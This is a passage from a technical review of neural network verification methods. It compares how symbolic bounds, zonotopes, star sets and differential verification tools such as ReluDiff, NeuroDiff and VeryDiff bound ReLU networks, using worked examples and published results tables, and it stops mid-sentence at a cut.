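Backward substitution starts from the output and simplifies 2h − h to h before replacing h with a linear bound. The upper line gives an upper bound of r. The lower bound depends on the slope of the lower line. The line h ≥ 0 gives 0, which makes the result exact. The line parallel to the upper one, with slope 1/2, gives −r/2, as the zonotope does, and h ≥ x gives −r. Collecting the coefficients first removes the duplicated error, and choosing the flat lower line removes the rest.

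| Method | What it keeps of h | Bound on 2h − h | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, ReluVal | Two numbers | [−r, 2r] | 2r |
| Forward parallel lines | Two equations in x | [−r, 1.5r] | 1.5r |
| Fresh error variable | One equation in x, plus a named error | [−r/2, r] | 0.5r |
| Backward substitution, slope 0 | h itself, until the terms are collected | [0, r] | 0 |

All the excess widths are proportional to the radius r, so a method that proves a property for a small perturbation can fail for a larger one. Suppose the margin is 2h − h + 0.1. The true minimum is 0.1 at every radius, so the property always holds. Intervals and forward parallel lines prove it only below r = 0.1, and the zonotope only below r = 0.2. Backward substitution with slope 0 proves it at any radius.

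### Symbolic methods as convex relaxations

Salman and colleagues place DeepZ, Neurify and Fast-Lin in their general convex framework because bounding a ReLU between parallel lines is a convex relaxation. They describe all three methods as using one lower and one upper line with the same slope. DeepZ and Fast-Lin give numerically identical bounds, although DeepZ pushes a zonotope forward and Fast-Lin substitutes lines backward. In the example, backward substitution with slope 1/2 gives the same interval as the zonotope, [−r/2, r].

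They also say Neurify produces the same numbers as Fast-Lin. This is not true of the two forward equations described above, which give [−r, 1.5r]. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, explain how later Neurify code differs. It keeps one equation per neuron, which assumes every earlier ReLU is on its lower line, and a table of how much moving each earlier ReLU to its upper line could change the value. In the example, 2h has the equation x and an error of up to r, while h has x/2 and an error of up to r/2. The later code subtracts the errors ReLU by ReLU, which leaves x/2 with an error of up to r/2, or [−r/2, r]. This describes the same set as the zonotope, measured from its lower edge instead of its centre, so the claim about Neurify fits this version.

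ReluVal also uses a convex relaxation for an unstable first-layer neuron, but a crude one that encloses the ReLU in a rectangle of width u − l and height u. When l = −r and u = r, the rectangle's area is 2r², compared with r² for the parallelogram between Neurify's lines and r²/2 for the triangle.

Convex and symbolic methods thus differ mostly in how they are described. In Salman and colleagues' framework, if the bounds l and u are fixed, symbolic bookkeeping with these lines cannot give a tighter result than the linear program over the triangles.

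### A variable for each ReLU's output

*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) keeps exact linear expressions for stable neurons, but gives each unstable neuron a new variable s for its output, known only to lie between 0 and the neuron's upper bound. The enclosing shape is again ReluVal's cruder rectangle, but later expressions use the same s wherever that output appears, so its terms can cancel. In the cancellation example, 2s − s = s, so the method gives exactly [0, r], whereas DeepZ gives [−r/2, r].

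The drawback is that s has no link to the inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], and the output is 2x + 3y − max(0, x − y). The ReLU is unstable, with an upper bound of 1.5, so they compute 2x + 3y − s and get [20, 27]. The true range is [21.5, 26]. DeepZ's step replaces the ReLU with 0.6(x − y) + 0.3 + 0.3e, which gives [21.2, 26.4], because the x and y terms in the replacement combine with those in the rest of the expression. The better kind of variable therefore depends on how later layers use the neuron.

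Li and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks and box-shaped input regions, intervals with their symbolic propagation are at least as precise as zonotopes without it. The theorem concerns an older zonotope method, which replaced an unstable neuron with an unrelated interval, and does not apply to DeepZ. They also proved that using zonotopes instead of intervals in their method does not improve precision on such networks, but it can help with max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. If x₁ = 2 + e₁ + e₂ and x₂ = 2 + e₁ − e₂, the interval version bounds the larger of the two by [0, 4], while the zonotope version gives [1, 4].

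The argument for the method assumes small perturbations. Most of a network's operations are affine, and when inputs stay close to a given point, many ReLUs are stable, so the method can reduce long chains of layers to exact linear expressions. As the perturbation radius grows, unstable ReLUs interrupt more of these chains, and the method has fewer exact expressions to use.

### What each new variable costs

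A tool that expresses bounds only in terms of the inputs stores two coefficients per input for each neuron, regardless of the network's depth or the number of unstable ReLUs. For each neuron, a zonotope stores one coefficient per input and one for each unstable neuron so far. Each layer multiplies its weights by this matrix of coefficients, so each unstable neuron adds a column to the matrix in all later multiplications.

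In a network with 784 inputs and layers of 1,000 neurons, the matrix has 784 + 500 = 1,284 columns after five layers if 10 per cent of the neurons are unstable. If half are unstable, it has 3,284, and the next multiplication takes about 2.6 times as much work. When every neuron is unstable, the matrix at layer k includes the errors from all k − 1 earlier layers, and the total work for m layers of n neurons grows as m²n³, the same rate as CROWN's. The work in Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier VeriNet grows in the same way, because its table of errors has one column for every earlier hidden neuron.

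A larger perturbation therefore makes a zonotope both looser and slower. Singh and colleagues observed this with DeepZ, whose running time rose with the radius because more neurons needed a variable. They tested a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to resist perturbations, on 100 images. At r = 0.1, DeepZ proved robustness for 97 per cent of the images in an average of 5 seconds. At 0.2 it proved 79 per cent in 7 seconds, and at 0.3 it proved 37 per cent in 17 seconds. Some of the unproved images may have counterexamples at the larger radii, so lost precision may not explain the whole drop. On a small fully connected network, DeepZ matched Fast-Lin's precision and was up to 2.5 times faster.

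Backward substitution needs no extra columns because it ends with expressions in the inputs alone, but it needs a separate pass for each neuron. Current tools can shorten those passes by using forward equations, which take little computation. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that computes forward equations for the whole network before starting the backward passes. At each layer on the way back, the method can insert the stored equations to get a quick bound. If this bound shows that a ReLU is stable, the pass for that neuron stops, with no loss of precision. Kouvaros and colleagues report gains of up to 40 per cent on large image networks (ResNet18 and ResNet34), but little or nothing on small ones.

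### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

In a zonotope, each variable ranges over [−1, 1] independently of the others, so the set is always symmetric around its centre. Several extensions remove this restriction by adding constraints on the variables.

A star set has a centre c, generator vectors v₁ to v_m and a system of linear inequalities. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points

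c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where Pα ≤ q.

If the only inequalities are −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 for every i, the star set is a zonotope. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* notes that ReluVal's lower and upper bound equations also each correspond to a star set, whose free variables are the network's inputs. Affine layers transform a star set's centre and generators exactly and leave its inequalities unchanged.

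At an unstable ReLU, a verifier that uses star sets can take an exact or an approximate step. The exact step splits the star into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z ≤ 0, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the second part. This loses no precision, but the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. The approximate step keeps a single star and adds one variable for the neuron's output, along with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. In the cancellation example, the approximate step gives [0, r].

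The added precision makes concretisation harder. Computing a zonotope's range takes one sum of absolute values, but computing a star set's range generally takes two linear programs, which grow with the number of variables and inequalities. Tumlin and colleagues encountered this problem with their tool NNV3, which extends star sets to video, graphs and uncertain weights. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers, they let the weights of one layer vary by 0.2 per cent of their range and proved that the classification was safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. But varying wide layers, or several layers at once, made the linear programs much slower. For networks that exact analysis cannot handle, NNV3 offers a sampling mode with only probabilistic guarantees.

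Constrained zonotopes give nearly the same result by starting with a zonotope, whose variables stay between −1 and 1, and adding linear constraints that link those variables. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) starts from DeepZ's ReLU step and adds two constraints per unstable neuron, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Together with the parallelogram's upper edge, these form the three sides of the triangle. In the cancellation example, the constraints amount to e₂ ≥ 2|e₁| − 1. At x = −r this forces e₂ to be 1, which rules out the impossible output of −r/2, and the range is exactly [0, r]. The verifier again needs linear programs to find this range.

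Other extensions change the kind of variable or formula. Hybrid zonotopes, which Debbas and colleagues suggest for future work, add variables that can take only two values. These variables can encode whether each ReLU is on or off, which makes the representation exact, but computing bounds from it requires mixed-integer programming.

Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the variables, such as e₁² or e₁e₂, and can therefore describe curved and non-convex sets. For x = r·e₁, the best quadratic approximation of the ReLU is

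h ≈ (r/2)e₁ + (r/2)e₁² + r/16,

with an error of at most r/16, compared with r/4 for the best line. However, the verifier then has to bound a polynomial. If it finds the exact range of the quadratic, h lies in [−r/8, 9r/8], which is narrower overall than the zonotope's [−r/2, r]. If it takes the shortcut of treating e₁² as an unrelated number between 0 and 1, the result is [−r/2, 9r/8], which is wider. The number of possible terms also grows quickly as layers multiply variables together, so a practical tool has to merge or drop terms.

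### A test of zonotopes at five radii

Debbas and colleagues measured how plain and constrained zonotopes behave as the perturbation grows, in a study of quantisation rather than robustness. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. They bounded how far the quantised network's outputs can be from the original's anywhere in a box of inputs, using ten ACAS Xu networks, three levels of precision and five radii around a single input point. They compared the zonotopes with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, which tracks bounds on the difference between the two networks.

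| Radius, in 256ths | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The numbers are average widths of the output bounds, so smaller is better. The constraints made the zonotopes 36 to 39 per cent narrower at every radius, so their relative benefit hardly changed even as the widths grew several hundredfold. Plain zonotopes took 1 to 3 milliseconds throughout. Constrained ones took 94 milliseconds at the smallest radius and 691 at the largest, where they were slightly slower than QEBVerif.

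Constrained zonotopes gave the tightest average bounds at the two smallest radii, and QEBVerif gave the tightest at the three larger radii. The radius at which QEBVerif became tighter also depended on the precision. With 10 bits, it was already tighter at a radius of 6.

This is weak evidence about zonotopes and symbolic bounds in general, because the tools also differ in what they track. The zonotope methods analyse the two networks separately, then subtract the results. At a radius of 19, their bounds changed by less than 0.3 per cent between 6 and 10 bits, even though more bits make the quantisation error smaller. Most of the width must therefore have been overestimation caused by analysing the networks separately. Giving both networks the same input variables did not help, presumably because each network's ReLUs still had their own error variables. The average width was 361.18 with shared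 input variables and 361.11 without them. QEBVerif's advantage at large radii probably comes from tracking the difference between the networks directly. Zonotopes can also do this. Debbas and colleagues cite 2025 work by Teuber and colleagues, who used differential zonotopes to track how two networks relate.

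## How can one verifier use both techniques?

At each pair of ReLUs, a verifier that tracks the difference between two networks must bound a nonlinear function and carry those bounds through later layers without counting the same error twice. Paulsen and Wang's NeuroDiff uses a convex relaxation for the first task and new symbolic variables for the second. Each technique works without the other, so an experimenter can switch one off and measure what the other contributes.

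### Why subtracting two analyses fails

Engineers often compress a trained network to fit a small device, for example by rounding its weights or setting some of them to zero. Differential verification proves that two networks of the same shape, f and f′, give nearly the same output throughout a region:

|f′(x) − f(x)| < output tolerance, for every x in the region.

Papers often write ε for the output tolerance, the letter that others use for the perturbation radius.

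Bounding two networks separately and subtracting the ranges cannot prove even that a network equals itself. If its output range is [0, 1], the subtraction gives [−1, 1]. Joining the two networks into one that takes a shared input and outputs f′ − f helps surprisingly little. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, joined two identical copies of a network this way and gave the result to existing verifiers. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly could not prove equality however long it ran. On a small example with a rounded copy, subtracting separate ranges gave a bound 48.7 wide, and ReluVal's symbolic bounds with shared inputs gave 40.5. ReluDiff, which bounds the difference layer by layer, gave 7.3.

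Shared inputs help only until the first unstable ReLU, where each copy gets its own approximation error.

### Carrying the difference forward

ReluDiff pairs each neuron of f with its counterpart in f′. Suppose a neuron outputs h in the first network and h′ in the second, and the next layer multiplies these by the weights w and w′. Then

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

The first term scales the difference built up so far, and the second adds the new difference that the weights cause. Summing over the incoming neurons, plus any difference in the added constants, gives the difference before the next ReLU. The verifier still needs bounds on h itself, so it also runs an ordinary single-network analysis.

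Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero. If the networks are identical, both terms stay zero in every layer, and ReluDiff proves equality in under a second. If one is a compressed copy of the other, the weight differences are small, and *SimCert* (2026), a paper on certifying compressed networks, gives this as the reason layer-by-layer bounds are tighter.

The ReLU step has nine cases, because each neuron of a pair can be always on, always off or unstable. If both neurons are stable, their difference is still linear after the ReLU, so ReluDiff keeps an equation for it. If either is unstable, ReluDiff replaces the equation with numeric lower and upper bounds.

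When the final bound exceeds the tolerance, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a violation, then splits the region in two and tries again. It splits the input that most affects the difference between the two networks' outputs, which need not be the one that most affects either output. In one example, x₁ influences the first network's output more than x₂ does, with scores of 1.65 and 0.5. For the difference, the scores are 0.15 and 1, so ReluDiff splits x₂. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 test properties, and none of the tools Paulsen and colleagues compared it with proved more than 413.

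### The convex step: tilted planes

NeuroDiff keeps this design and changes what happens at unstable neurons. Let n be the value before the ReLU in the first network and n + d the value in the second. The difference after the ReLU is

z = max(0, n + d) − max(0, n).

The value z depends on both n and d, so its graph is a surface with four flat pieces: z equals d where both neurons are on, 0 where both are off, n + d where only the second is on, and −n where only the first is on. Enclosing this surface requires planes, whereas lines are enough for a single ReLU.

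A simple fact about ReLUs makes the planes easy to find. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and never rises by more than its input does. If d is positive, z therefore lies between 0 and d, and if d is negative, z lies between d and 0. Whatever n is,

min(0, d) ≤ z ≤ max(0, d).

The right-hand side is itself a ReLU, applied to the difference, so the verifier can reuse the top edge of the triangle relaxation. It already has a linear upper bound U on d. Let l and u be the smallest and largest values of U over the region. The upper bound on z is then:

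- U, if l ≥ 0
- 0, if u ≤ 0
- u(U − l)/(u − l), if l < 0 < u

Each of these is at least 0 and at least U throughout the region, so it is at least max(0, d) and therefore at least z.

The lower bound on z mirrors the upper bound. Let L be a linear lower bound on d, with smallest value l and largest value u. The lower bound on z is L if u ≤ 0, 0 if l ≥ 0, and −l(L − u)/(u − l) otherwise. This is sound because it never exceeds either 0 or L.

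The first pair of neurons in Paulsen and Wang's running example shows the result. The first network computes 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ and the second, with rounded weights, 2x₁ − 2x₂, with both inputs between −2 and 2. The difference before the ReLU is d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which ranges over [−0.4, 0.4]. The planes are

0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2 ≤ z ≤ 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2.

The paper misprints the upper plane's coefficients as 0.5. ReluDiff's planes are flat, bounding z between −0.4 and 0.4. The main algorithm in the ReluDiff paper is looser in this case because it uses the second neuron's own maximum, 8, as the upper bound. A footnote gives the tighter value, which the NeuroDiff paper uses for its comparison.

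The tilted planes are 0.4 apart everywhere, and the flat planes are 0.8 apart. Both pairs would give [−0.4, 0.4] if the verifier concretised z immediately. But the tilted planes still contain x₁ and x₂, which later terms can cancel if the verifier waits.

These planes ignore n, which makes them less precise. In the example, n and d always have the same sign, so z is never negative, yet the lower plane falls to −0.4. NeuroDiff recovers some precision when one neuron of the pair is always on. If the second is always on, z never exceeds d, so U is a valid upper bound even where it is negative. If the first is always on, z = max(−n, d), so L is a valid lower bound, and the smallest value of n can also tighten the upper plane. For example, with n in [1, 3] and d in [−2, 2], the general upper plane is 0.5d + 1. Since −n is at most −1, the plane can start at −1 instead of 0 at d = −2, which gives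 0.75d + 0.5.

### The symbolic step: naming the difference

The two planes have the same weakness as Neurify's two equations, because later terms can use different ones for the same z. NeuroDiff therefore introduces a new variable for z, much as a zonotope does for a ReLU's error. In the running example, x₃ stands for the first pair's difference. NeuroDiff records the two planes as bounds on x₃ and uses x₃ in all later layers. It substitutes the planes for x₃ only when it concretises, after combining the x₃ terms.

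If z replaces h in the earlier cancellation example, and both networks have the same later weights, the outputs differ by 2z − z, whose true range is [0, 0.4]. Flat planes give [−1.2, 1.2] and tilted planes give [−0.8, 0.8]. When the variable x₃ represents z, the difference simplifies to 2x₃ − x₃ = x₃, which gives [−0.4, 0.4].

In NeuroDiff, each technique depends on the other. Li and colleagues' variable for a ReLU's output, described earlier, has only constant bounds and so loses its link to the inputs. NeuroDiff's variable keeps that link because its bounds are the planes from the convex step. Using the variable also ensures that the planes' remaining error enters the final bound only once.

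New variables can also depend on earlier ones. Suppose NeuroDiff adds a variable x₄ for a pair in the second layer. The planes that bound x₄ would contain x₃, so evaluating any expression with x₄ would mean looking up x₄, then x₃, and so on back through the network. The verifier would have to repeat this for every piece of a split region. To avoid this, NeuroDiff replaces x₃ in the bounds of x₄ with the planes for x₃ before it creates x₄, so no added variable refers to another.

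Replacing an expression with a new variable hides the earlier variables in it. If x₄ replaces an expression that contains x₃, and the output layer subtracts another neuron's x₃ term from x₄, the two x₃ terms cannot cancel. Introducing a variable for every unstable neuron can therefore give a worse result than introducing variables for only a few.

Each variable also adds to the running time, as in a zonotope, so NeuroDiff caps the number of variables at

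N = N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3 + …,

where N_k is the number of unstable neurons in layer k, and gives them to the earliest unstable neurons, because errors from early layers have the most layers in which to grow. With 60 unstable neurons in each of three layers, the cap is 60 + 30 + 20 = 110. The first layer gets 60 variables, the second gets 50 and the third gets none.

### Four bounds on the same two networks

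The running example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Paulsen and Wang bound the difference between the original and rounded networks in four ways.

| Method | Bound on f′ − f | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis, then subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff: layer by layer, flat planes | [−3.11, 2.56] | 5.67 |
| Tilted planes | [−1.97, 1.42] | 3.39 |
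| Tilted planes and the variable x₃ | [−1.65, 1.18] | 2.83 |

The separate analysis already uses Neurify's linear bounds in the inputs, and it finds almost the same equations for both networks. The upper bounds, for example, are about 0.71x₁ − 2.35x₂ + 7.98 for the original and 0.75x₁ − 2.25x₂ + 8.00 for the rounded one. But to get a sound upper bound on the difference, the analysis has to subtract the original's lower bound from the rounded network's upper bound, and the constants alone in these two bounds differ by about 14.5.

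Tracking the difference directly removes 87 per cent of the width. The tilted planes then remove 40 per cent of what is left, and the variable removes a further 17 per cent. For a single pass to produce a proof, the output tolerance must exceed 21.83 with the first method and 1.65 with the last. If the tolerance is smaller than that, NeuroDiff splits the region, analyses the pieces in parallel, and returns "undetermined" if time runs out. Unlike ReluDiff, it does not search for counterexamples.

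These percentages are for one tiny network at one radius. They also depend on the order of the steps, because the variable comes last, when the least error is left to remove.

### Differential zonotopes

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) replaced NeuroDiff's pairs of equations with zonotopes. Its tool, VeryDiff, propagates three zonotopes together, one for each of the two networks and one for their difference. All three share the input variables, and the difference zonotope also keeps the error variables from both networks so that a later step can cancel them.

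The affine step is the same two-term formula, applied to the centre and to each coefficient. In six of the nine ReLU cases, the new difference follows linearly from zonotopes that the tool already has. The other three cases need a fresh error variable. If both neurons are unstable and d ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the step amounts to

z = λd − λl − μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = max(|l|, u)/2.

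For the first pair in the running example, this gives 0.5d + 0.2e_new, the same planes as NeuroDiff's. When the range of d is not centered on zero, the zonotope is looser because its planes must be parallel. With l = −0.1 and u = 0.9, the zonotope's planes are 0.9 apart everywhere, while NeuroDiff's are between 0.1 and 0.9 apart.

In exchange, earlier variables stay in the expression and can still cancel, because the zonotope's new variable represents only the new error, whereas NeuroDiff's replaces the whole difference, including any earlier variables in it. VeryDiff can therefore add a variable for the error at every unstable pair that needs an approximation, without choosing among them, though each new variable adds a column to its matrices.

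Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with NeuroDiff on the property that NeuroDiff's code checks, which concerns a single output. With two minutes per task, VeryDiff proved 169 of 338 ACAS Xu tasks and NeuroDiff proved 121. On MNIST, VeryDiff proved 457 of 1,089 tasks and NeuroDiff proved 410. These results compare whole tools, including their splitting rules. Switching off VeryDiff's difference zonotope, so that the tool subtracts the two networks' zonotopes instead, better isolates the effect of tracking differences. On MNIST networks with 5 per cent of their neurons removed, VeryDiff proved 352 tasks with the difference zonotope and 23 without it. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, it proved 150 with it and 149 without it. Tracking differences evidently matters much less where splitting the input region is practical.

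The gains shrink when the weights differ more or the networks are deeper. Teuber and colleagues also left out the networks on which NeuroDiff was first tested. In those tests, each network was compared with a copy that differed only in storing its weights in 16 bits instead of 32. They note that no available equivalence tool has a principled argument that its proofs remain valid under floating-point rounding.

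A tight bound on the difference does not help with every property. With the difference zonotope, VeryDiff was slightly worse at proving that two networks always choose the same class. On one set of MNIST networks, it proved 1,401 tasks with the zonotope and 1,433 without it. Even if the two networks' margins differ by at most 0.5, a positive margin for the first does not guarantee a positive margin for the second.

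The bound becomes useful if the property covers only inputs on which the first network is confident. Classifiers often turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If a class has a probability of at least δ, its score exceeds every other score by a margin of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. The second network must then choose the same class if its margins differ from the first network's by less than this. Teuber and colleagues tested this weaker property on networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. VeryDiff proved it in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18, although α,β-CROWN had to run on a single processor thread.

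*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to pairs of networks with different activation functions. Computing on encrypted data requires a version of the network with polynomial activations, and the extension bounds how much this version can differ from the original. It again uses parallel planes to enclose the difference, now based on bounds on the original activation's slope and the polynomial's error.

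### Two inputs instead of two networks

Differential verification can also compare a network with itself on two nearby inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove robustness for all pairs of inputs in a large region, whereas local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input. The second term of the affine formula vanishes because the weights are identical, but the difference no longer starts at zero because the two inputs can differ.

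Encoding the starting difference takes some care. Let x and y both lie in [0, 1] and differ by at most r = 0.1. If both use the same variable, the verifier covers only pairs with x = y, which is unsound. If they use separate variables, the difference can be as large as 1. If y is x plus an extra term of up to 0.1, y can leave the permitted range. Athavale and colleagues solve this with a shared variable and two small private ones:

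x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂, y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃.

The difference, 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃, lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that this encoding contains exactly the permitted pairs. Splitting must also change, because cutting the input range at 0.5 would lose pairs with one input on each side. Their tool, TwoSafe, instead halves the range of an e variable, which produces overlapping pieces.

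No useful classifier can give the same class to every pair of nearby inputs x and y, since two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. TwoSafe therefore proves that the class stays the same whenever the network's confidence in its classification of x exceeds a threshold. A weaker version requires the network's confidence to exceed the threshold for both x and y, which suits systems that hand uncertain cases to a person.

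The previous tool for this problem had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe verified a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor measurements scaled to [−1, 1]. At r = 0.001, it proved the stronger property for every tested threshold from 0.6 to 0.99, in less than three seconds each and without splitting. At r = 0.01, it could prove the stronger property only for a threshold of 0.99. The weaker property also held for a threshold of 0.9, but TwoSafe found a counterexample to it for 0.6. The network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

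TwoSafe also verified an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs in six layers at r = 0.001, but only over part of its input space. Verifying the stronger property took 182 seconds at a confidence threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and timed out after two hours at 0.6. These proofs might hold only because the network never reaches the required confidence in this region, since Athavale and colleagues found no input there at which it does.

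## Which technique helped more as the perturbation grew?

When NeuroDiff used only one of its two techniques, the convex approximations helped more as the perturbation grew, and the variables for hidden neurons helped less. Using both gave far tighter bounds than either alone. Even at the largest perturbation, adding the variables to the convex approximations almost halved the bounds.

### The test on a large image network

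Paulsen and Wang compared NeuroDiff with ReluDiff+, a version of ReluDiff that they upgraded with Neurify's linear equations for each network's own values. NeuroDiff uses the same equations, so any advantage comes from how the tools bound the difference between two networks. Both tools could split the input region, and each had up to 12 threads and 30 minutes per task.

The hardest tasks compared an MNIST network with a copy whose weights were truncated from 32 to 16 bits. Paulsen and Wang describe the network as having four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, but Teuber and colleagues, who reused their MNIST networks, list the largest as having three. The tools had to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by less than 1 when each pixel of an image changes by up to p grey levels. Paulsen and Wang ran 100 such tasks at each p from 3 to 8, while the original ReluDiff experiments had stopped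 at 3.

ReluDiff+ began to have difficulty at p = 4, but NeuroDiff handled perturbations up to 6. Paulsen and Wang point out that the input box at p = 6 has about 10^138 times the volume of the box at p = 4. The ratio is this large mostly because the input has 784 pixels, and making the radius 1.5 times as large multiplies the volume by 1.5 for each pixel.

### Free pixels and tighter tolerances

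In a second experiment on the same network, a few randomly chosen pixels could take any value from 0 to 255 while the others stayed fixed. Each setting again had 100 tasks.

| Free pixels | Proved by NeuroDiff | Proved by ReluDiff+ | Seconds per proof, NeuroDiff | Seconds per proof, ReluDiff+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 16 |
| 18 | 100 | 88 | 5 | 147 |
| 21 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 635 |
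| 24 | 99 | 1 | 61 | 1,516 |
| 27 | 83 | 0 | 232 | – |

The times per proof come from the published totals minus 30 minutes for each unproved task. They show the trend better than the published speedups, which rise to 145 at 21 pixels and then fall to 3.6 at 27. At 27 pixels, ReluDiff+ ran out of time on all 100 tasks, so its total could not rise any further, and the lower speedup doesn't mean that NeuroDiff lost its advantage.

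Paulsen and Wang kept the regions fixed on the ACAS Xu networks, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and tightened the output tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05, NeuroDiff proved all 143 tasks and ReluDiff+ proved 141. At 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 and ReluDiff+ only 91. (The paper's text gives the difference at this tolerance as 53 tasks, but its results for the individual properties add up to a difference of 47.) NeuroDiff was sometimes slower on easy tasks because of the overhead of its extra variables, but only by seconds.

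These results show that the whole tool can handle harder tasks, but not which technique deserves the credit.

### Switching off one technique at a time

Paulsen and Wang ran four versions of the analysis on the large MNIST network to separate the effects of the two techniques. For each version, they averaged the smallest output tolerance it could prove in a single pass, without splitting the region. Smaller tolerances are better, and the numbers in brackets show how many times tighter each bound is than the baseline's.

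| p | Baseline (ReluDiff+) | Tilted planes only | Variables only | Both (NeuroDiff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 (1.39) | 0.43 (1.38) | 0.20 (2.93) |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.70 (1.46) | 0.87 (1.18) | 0.36 (2.85) |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 (1.52) | 1.47 (1.09) | 0.56 (2.87) |
| 6 | 2.29 | 1.47 (1.55) | 2.19 (1.04) | 0.79 (2.90) |
| 7 | 3.02 | 1.92 (1.58) | 2.96 (1.02) | 1.04 (2.91) |
| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 (1.59) | 3.77 (1.01) | 1.30 (2.93) |

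At p = 3, the two techniques are almost equally useful on their own. By p = 8, the planes give bounds 1.59 times tighter than the baseline, while the variables give almost no improvement.

Variables still help at large perturbations when they are combined with the tilted planes (last column). At p = 8, adding variables to the planes reduces the average from 2.39 to 1.30, which is 1.8 times tighter. The improvement at p = 3 is 2.1 times, so the benefit of the variables shrinks only slightly. Adding the planes to the variables makes the bound about 2.2 times tighter at p = 3 and 2.9 times tighter at p = 8. The planes therefore help more at large perturbations whichever technique is added first, but the size of each contribution depends heavily on the order.

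The techniques also complement each other more as p grows. At p = 3, the planes alone lower the average by 0.17 and the variables alone by 0.16. Together they lower it by 0.39, which is 0.06 more than the sum. At p = 8, the planes alone lower it by 1.41 and the variables alone by 0.03, but together they lower it by 2.50, which is 1.06 more than the sum.

However, the combination does not slow the growth of the bounds. From p = 3 to p = 8, NeuroDiff's bounds stay nearly three times tighter than the baseline's, but their average grows 6.5-fold, compared with 6.4-fold for the baseline.

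### Why the variables need stable neurons or tilted planes

Paulsen and Wang conclude that the variables work well when much of the network is already stable, and that the planes help most when the intervals for the differences before each ReLU are wide but still contain a lot of symbolic information. They checked both explanations by inspecting their MNIST results by hand, but did not report how many neurons were stable.

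A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two pairs of neurons in the first layer have differences x₃ and x₄ after their ReLUs. As in the earlier running example, flat planes bound each difference between −0.4 and 0.4, and tilted planes bound each between P − 0.2 and P + 0.2, where P = 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂. In the second layer, pairs a and b both receive the difference x₃ − x₄, and their differences after the ReLUs are z_a and z_b. The output difference is 2z_a − z_b. Every bound is symmetric around zero, so the table gives only the upper end.

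| Method | a and b always on | a and b unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Flat planes | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Flat planes, with x₃ and x₄ as variables | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Tilted planes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Tilted planes, with x₃ and x₄ as variables | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the second layer is always on, both pairs pass x₃ − x₄ through unchanged, so the output simplifies to x₃ − x₄. In this case, the variables make the bound three times tighter with either kind of plane.

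If the second layer is unstable, flat planes replace x₃ − x₄ with the constants −0.8 and 0.8. The variables disappear before they can cancel, so introducing them doesn't tighten the bound. Tilted planes keep the variables by bounding each second-layer difference between 0.5(x₃ − x₄) − 0.2 and 0.5(x₃ − x₄) + 0.2. The variables then partly cancel in the output, and the bound falls from 1.2 to 0.8.

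A larger perturbation makes more neurons unstable, so symbolic variables used without the planes are kept through fewer layers. This is probably why, in the ablation, the variables stop helping on their own but still help when combined with the planes.

The example also shows that adding too many variables can loosen the bound. Suppose NeuroDiff gives new variables to a and b as well. It then replaces x₃ and x₄ with their planes, and the P terms cancel. This leaves each new variable with only the constant bounds −0.4 and 0.4, and the output bound goes back up to 1.2.

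### From tighter bounds to completed proofs

The ablation measures bounds from a single pass, whereas the earlier experiment counted the tasks that the tools completed with splitting. The two sets of results seem to be linked, although Paulsen and Wang don't make the connection. A single pass proves a task when its bound is below the tolerance of 1. The baseline's average bound first exceeds 1 at p = 4 (1.02), and NeuroDiff's at p = 7 (1.04). In the earlier experiment, ReluDiff+ began to have difficulty at p = 4, and NeuroDiff handled perturbations up to p = 6.

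Interpolating between the rows of the ablation table gives the perturbation at which each version's average would reach 1:

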